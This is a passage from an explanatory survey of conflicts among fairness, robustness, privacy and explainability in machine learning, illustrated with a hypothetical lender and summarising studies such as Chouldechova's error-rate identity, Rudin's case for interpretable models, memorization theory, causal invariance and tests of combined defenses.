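If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ, and it does differ whenever the base rates do. Suppose precision is 80% and the model misses 30% of defaulters in both groups, while half of group 1 and a fifth of group 0 would default:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
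|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Would default | 1,000 | 400 |
| Defaulters flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Good payers wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Share of good payers wrongly flagged | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The lender can choose which measure will differ, but something has to:

| Equal in both groups | What differs | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (80%) and defaulters missed (30%) | Good payers wrongly flagged | 17.5% | 4.4% |
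| Precision (80%) and good payers wrongly flagged (4.4%) | Defaulters missed | 82.5% | 30% |
| Defaulters missed (30%) and good payers wrongly flagged (17.5%) | Precision | 80% | 50% |

A useful model avoids the conflict only if the base rates are equal or it never flags a good payer. Better prediction reduces it. At 95% precision, the false positive rates in the first row would be 3.7% and 0.9%.

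Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 Florida defendants, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed, no cut-off that kept the ratings equally reliable could have equalized both error rates. Similarly, the hypothetical lender from the first section makes equally reliable refusals in both groups, but refuses good payers from group 1 more often because 46% of group 1 would default, compared with 28% of group 0.

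How much the gap matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the lender charged them 14% interest and everyone else 6%, good payers in group 1 would pay about 1 percentage point more on average than good payers in group 0. If it offered them free debt advice instead, people flagged wrongly would lose little, and the lender might worry more about the people it failed to flag.

Fairness is therefore several requirements that can exclude one another. This supports the view that principles have to be weighed, although here the weighing happens within a single principle. It also means lawmakers who want a separate, testable fairness requirement must first choose a measure of fairness. The identity contains no term for robustness or explainability, so it cannot show that fairness conflicts with either.

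The other theorems also depend on conditions. Fokkema and colleagues' result assumes a model under which similar people need opposite advice, Konstantinov and Lampert's assumes an attacker who can corrupt the data, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's assumes a simple model that groups together people who differ. Before accepting that a proved conflict applies to it, the lender should check whether its case meets the theorem's conditions.

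### What interpretable models cost

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects the common assumption that a model simple enough to read must be less accurate. She reproduces a chart from DARPA, the US defense research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no scale, and it is not based on data.

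Cynthia Rudin argues that simple methods often perform about as well as complicated ones on properly prepared structured data with meaningful columns, such as ages, debts and payment dates. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. A model with three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate.

The comparison is limited because reoffending is hard to predict, and a simple model can more easily match a complicated one when neither predicts very well. Images are also a different case, because Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains there, though she thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. She had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a completely opaque model, but allowed that one might exist.

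Her work on New York City's electrical grid suggests that interpretability can even improve accuracy. On a fixed dataset, the methods her team tried for predicting failures performed within 1% of each other. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the method did, which is good evidence that explainability serves other properties. Similarly, a lender might notice that its model scores applicants higher when their income is missing, and discover that one branch had never entered the figures.

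Simple models also give people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 2% of forms with two entries.

Some of the resistance to simple models is commercial. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could work out the answer from three published rules. The lender may face a real conflict between interpretability and the price of its software, but changing the supplier or contract could resolve it. Since loan applications are structured data, the lender should build an interpretable model and compare it with an opaque model before paying for one.

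### Fairness at almost no cost, and at a higher one

Developers often say that they cannot pursue fairness because it reduces a model's accuracy, which is not one of the five properties. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested this on four problems where an organization could help only some of the people who needed it. In Johnson County, Kansas, the task was to choose which 500 people at risk of returning to jail would receive mental health outreach. The other tasks were to choose apartment buildings to inspect in San Jose, students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and classroom fundraising projects that needed support.

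The team measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom the program would reach. The original models heavily favored some groups, with disparities from 50% in Kansas to as much as 250% in El Salvador. The team then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalize recall without lengthening the list, and tested the cut-offs on data from a later period. Fairness improved substantially in all four cases. Precision, the share of places that went to people who needed them, changed by less than 1 percentage point.

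A likely reason is that people just above and just below the cut-off were about equally likely to need help. Suppose the Kansas program gives 40 of its 500 places to different people. If 48% of those who lose a place need help, compared with 45% of those who gain one, the program reaches about one fewer person in need. If the model is much worse at finding need among those who gain a place, and only 20% of them need help, the program reaches 11 fewer and precision falls by more than 2 percentage points.

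Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger costs in that situation, and also where resources are less scarce. The second condition matters to the lender, which approves more than half of its applicants. Later measurements do show higher costs:

| Task | Method | Change in fairness | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | Training that hides sex and race from the predictions | Women's rate of favorable predictions rose from 30% to 90% of men's | 84.4% to 78.0% |
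| Judging from photographs whether people are under 30 | Penalty for unequal error rates | The gap in error rates between the sexes fell from 28 to 11 points | 80.3% to 76.9% |

The first result comes from Duddu and colleagues, and the second from Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. Both sets of developers retrained the model and evaluated its predictions for everyone, whereas the Kansas team only changed who filled a fixed number of places. The census experiment also aimed for demographic parity, which even a perfect predictor violates when incomes differ between groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* found a loss of 1.4 points from making decisions equally reliable on American credit scores, the data closest to the lender's.

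How much developers must give up to make a model fair therefore varies. The policy results count against the view that they must always sacrifice fairness, and support making it a separate requirement. In the Kansas data, every model the team considered was substantially unfair until the team adjusted the cut-offs, so choosing the fairest model would not have been enough. In lending, however, separate cut-offs for each group may be unlawful.

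### Memorization as a common cause

If many conflicts had the same cause, developers could predict them and perhaps treat them together. Duddu and colleagues propose two related causes. Overfitting means that a model does well on its training data but worse on new data. Memorization concerns single records, and they measure it by comparing models trained with and without record $i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ included}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

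Suppose one past borrower was a beekeeper with a very irregular income. If models classify her correctly 95% of the time when her record is in the training data and 40% of the time when it isn't, her score is the difference, 0.55. Her record strongly affects the result, which may help an attacker find out that the lender used it.

Eight factors influence overfitting and memorization:

| Factor | At the lender |
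|---|---|
| Size of the training data | How many past loans it has |
| Length of the data's "tail" | How many kinds of borrower have only a few records |
| Number of inputs | How many entries the form has |
| Preference for stable features | Whether the model relies on payment history, which keeps its meaning, or on postcodes |
| Smoothness of the training objective | Whether small changes to the model change its error gradually or abruptly |
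| Distinguishability of outputs | Whether scores reveal which data, group or model they came from |
| Distance from the decision boundary | How close past applicants lie to the cut-off |
| Capacity | How many parameters the model has |

To predict a side effect, a developer looks for a factor that links a defense to a risk. For example, distance from the decision boundary links fairness training to the risk of attacks with altered inputs, as in Tran and colleagues' experiments with photographs of faces.

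The survey covers seven defenses and eight risks. For the defenses closest to the five properties, it found these effects:

| Defense | Altered inputs | Poisoned records | Copying the model | Finding out whose data it used | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower risk | Attacks can still work | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Removing unusual records | Lower | Lower | Not studied | Higher | Higher |
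| Fairness training | Higher | Higher | Not studied | Higher | Lower |
| Explanations | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Mixed |

Removing unusual records increases discrimination, since a small group's records may look unusual only because they are rare. A lender that deletes unusual applications to remove brokers' forgeries could also delete much of its data on group 1.

Duddu and colleagues listed 14 pairs that nobody had studied and used census data to test predictions about two of them. They first predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct people's data from a model's outputs. Fairness training raised the attacker's error from 0.85 to 0.95 with 10 inputs but made almost no difference with 20 or 30, as they had also expected.

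They also predicted that explanations would leak the overall makeup of the training data. An attacker who saw only explanations tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of that data. With 15 inputs, the attacker was right 65% to 81% of the time, depending on the explanation method, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 inputs, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Larger models leaked more.

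Both predictions were correct, but the team picked these pairs because it already had the necessary software, and both pairs concerned privacy. Some of the team's survey results also fit the theory poorly. In studies of adversarial training, neither the amount of training data nor the capacity of the model affected the gap between classes, although both should matter if overfitting and memorization cause that gap. Duddu and colleagues say that the framework shows correlations rather than causes and may be incomplete.

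Much of the survey fits the view that the properties compete, but the factors also suggest remedies, such as collecting more records of rare kinds of borrower, dropping redundant inputs or using a smaller model. A lender could try these before deciding how much fairness to give up.

### Stability under different changes

A second explanation starts from what each property asks a model to ignore. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution*, describe the properties as demands for stability:

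| Property | The model should stay stable when |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Someone's protected attribute changes |
| Robustness | The surroundings change, for example from one hospital to another |
| Privacy | One person's record enters or leaves the training data |
| Explainability | Irrelevant details change, while relevant changes should alter the result in an understandable way |

Some conflicts arise because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts well, including patterns that a fair or robust model should ignore. Developers create others when they suppress good patterns along with bad ones. The proposed remedy is to use a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, to block only the objectionable paths.

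To illustrate this, Binkyte and colleagues invented 6,000 patients in three hospitals and trained models to predict who would return within 30 days. Age affected readmission through laboratory results, through type of insurance, and directly. They treated the effect through laboratory results as legitimate and ruled out the other two, considering insurance type an unfair stand-in for age. Each hospital's policies also affected readmission, and its equipment left marks in the data that had no effect on anyone's health but could help a model's predictions.

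They compared five methods:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Use everything | Good accuracy, but worst for fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Add noise to every input | Lower accuracy, and an attacker could still infer people's insurance from their laboratory results |
| Penalize different predictions by age | Fairer, but less accurate and much less explainable |
| Vary the insurance entry in the training data and add extra simulated hospitals | Best at a hospital missing from the training data, and second best overall |
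| Use only laboratory results and the hospital's identity, following the graph | Best for accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The age penalty did badly because it could not separate the two routes. It weakened the influence of both laboratory results and insurance, and the model came to rely more on the equipment marks. With the graph, the developers could remove insurance and keep the laboratory results.

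Of these experiments, this one supports the integrated view most directly, because one change improved several properties at once. But its design favored that outcome. Binkyte and colleagues used one artificial world and one set of numbers, and the best method was given that world's true causal graph. They defined explainability as the share of a model's behavior that comes from legitimate inputs, so a model with only legitimate inputs automatically got a perfect score. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance, so any method that ignored insurance improved both. Only the graph-based method received the hospital's identity as an input. The method that did best at the unfamiliar hospital had trained on four extra simulated hospitals.

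The lender has no such graph, and to build one it would have to decide whether a postcode predicts default because of local job losses, past discrimination by banks, or both. Experts may disagree. Even a correct graph would not settle which paths are acceptable. If local job losses do cause defaults, some people would still think it unfair to refuse an applicant because of her neighbors' bad luck. Binkyte and colleagues accept that causal analysis only makes such disagreements explicit.

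The two explanations call for different remedies. If the lender's model has memorized odd cases, more loan records should help. If it relies on a pattern that holds in every record from the boom years but fails in a recession, more records from the same years will only reinforce the pattern. In that case, the lender needs data from other periods or knowledge of why people default. To find out which problem it has, the lender could double the training data from the same years and check whether the conflict shrinks. Neither remedy removes the constraint imposed by Chouldechova's identity, which applies even to a model that memorizes nothing and relies only on genuine causes, unless the model predicts perfectly.

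### Combining defenses

Even if each technique works alone, one may undo another. In 2024, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan proposed a short test for whether two defenses conflict when applied in order. If both belong to the same stage of development, they conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset, because it may overwrite the first. If they belong to different stages, they conflict when the first relies on a weakness that the second removes. For example, adversarial training can erase a watermark that a developer planted in the training data.

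On eight combinations that other researchers had already tested, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 90%, which weights conflicts and non-conflicts equally. A simpler rule, that defenses conflict only if they belong to the same stage, scored 40%. On 30 new combinations, the method scored 86% and the simpler rule 36%. But none of the 30 paired two defenses that both alter the training process, so the test did not cover adversarial training with fairness training, the pair that matters most for judging whether robustness harms fairness.

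Independent tests have since confirmed much of this work. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) selected 35 defenses from the literature, but they found no public code for 11 and could not repair faults in six more. They ran more than 700 combinations of defenses on a standard set of small photographs. They compared 15 pairs with earlier research, and their results matched at least one earlier finding for 13 pairs and contradicted earlier findings for three.

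Duddu and colleagues had predicted no conflict between adversarial training and explanations, but Sharma and colleagues found that the training made explanations less accurate. Results were already mixed in the 2024 paper, where adversarial training raised the error of explanations from 0.12 to 0.22 for pictures of clothing but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.15 for faces. Using a different measure, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training made a network's gradients look more sensible to people. Whether robustness helps explainability therefore depends on the images, the explanation method and what counts as a good explanation.

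The order of two defenses in the same stage also mattered in some combinations. For instance, changing the order in which unusual records are removed and a watermark is planted could greatly improve detection of the watermark. A lender that tests each technique separately, or tests them together in a different order from the one it will use, may learn little about its final system. These results support the integrated view's advice to test the finished system as a whole while measuring each property separately.

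None of the 15 pairs included a fairness technique, and the team left out defenses designed for tables of data, the kind of data a lender uses. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing how defenses affect other risks, notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind these interactions.

### Language models scored on several properties

HELM, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in 2022, found strong correlations among accuracy, robustness and fairness across the language models it covered. The more accurate models were usually also more robust and fairer.

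These correlations partly reflect how HELM defined its scores, so they support the integrated view less strongly than they seem to. To measure robustness, HELM altered the questions, for example by adding typing errors, and counted a model's worst result. To measure fairness, it made changes such as rewriting questions in another dialect. A model that gets few of the original questions right can hardly score well on either test. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and keeps nine tenths of those answers when the wording changes, while another answers 80% correctly and keeps only three quarters. The second scores higher for robustness, 60% to 54%, although rewording affects it more.

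A correlation across models also doesn't predict what will happen when a developer changes one model. Larger models may be better at everything, while a particular kind of training still improves one property and harms another. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested the effects of training on people's preferences between answers, a standard way to make language models more helpful. The training improved the models' judgments about ethics but made them less truthful and more likely to agree with stereotypes. These results fit the view that properties can compete, even though some had risen together in comparisons across models.

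Crude corrections can fail in the same way as the age penalty in the hospital simulation. Binkyte and colleagues mention that an effort to make the outputs of Google's Gemini more diverse led to historically inaccurate pictures. A more selective change would have varied the people in pictures of "a doctor" but not in pictures of a specific historical event.

If the lender uses a language model to read applications, a high rank on a general leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the next update will be both fairer and more robust. The lender has to test each update for both, using the kind of documents it receives.
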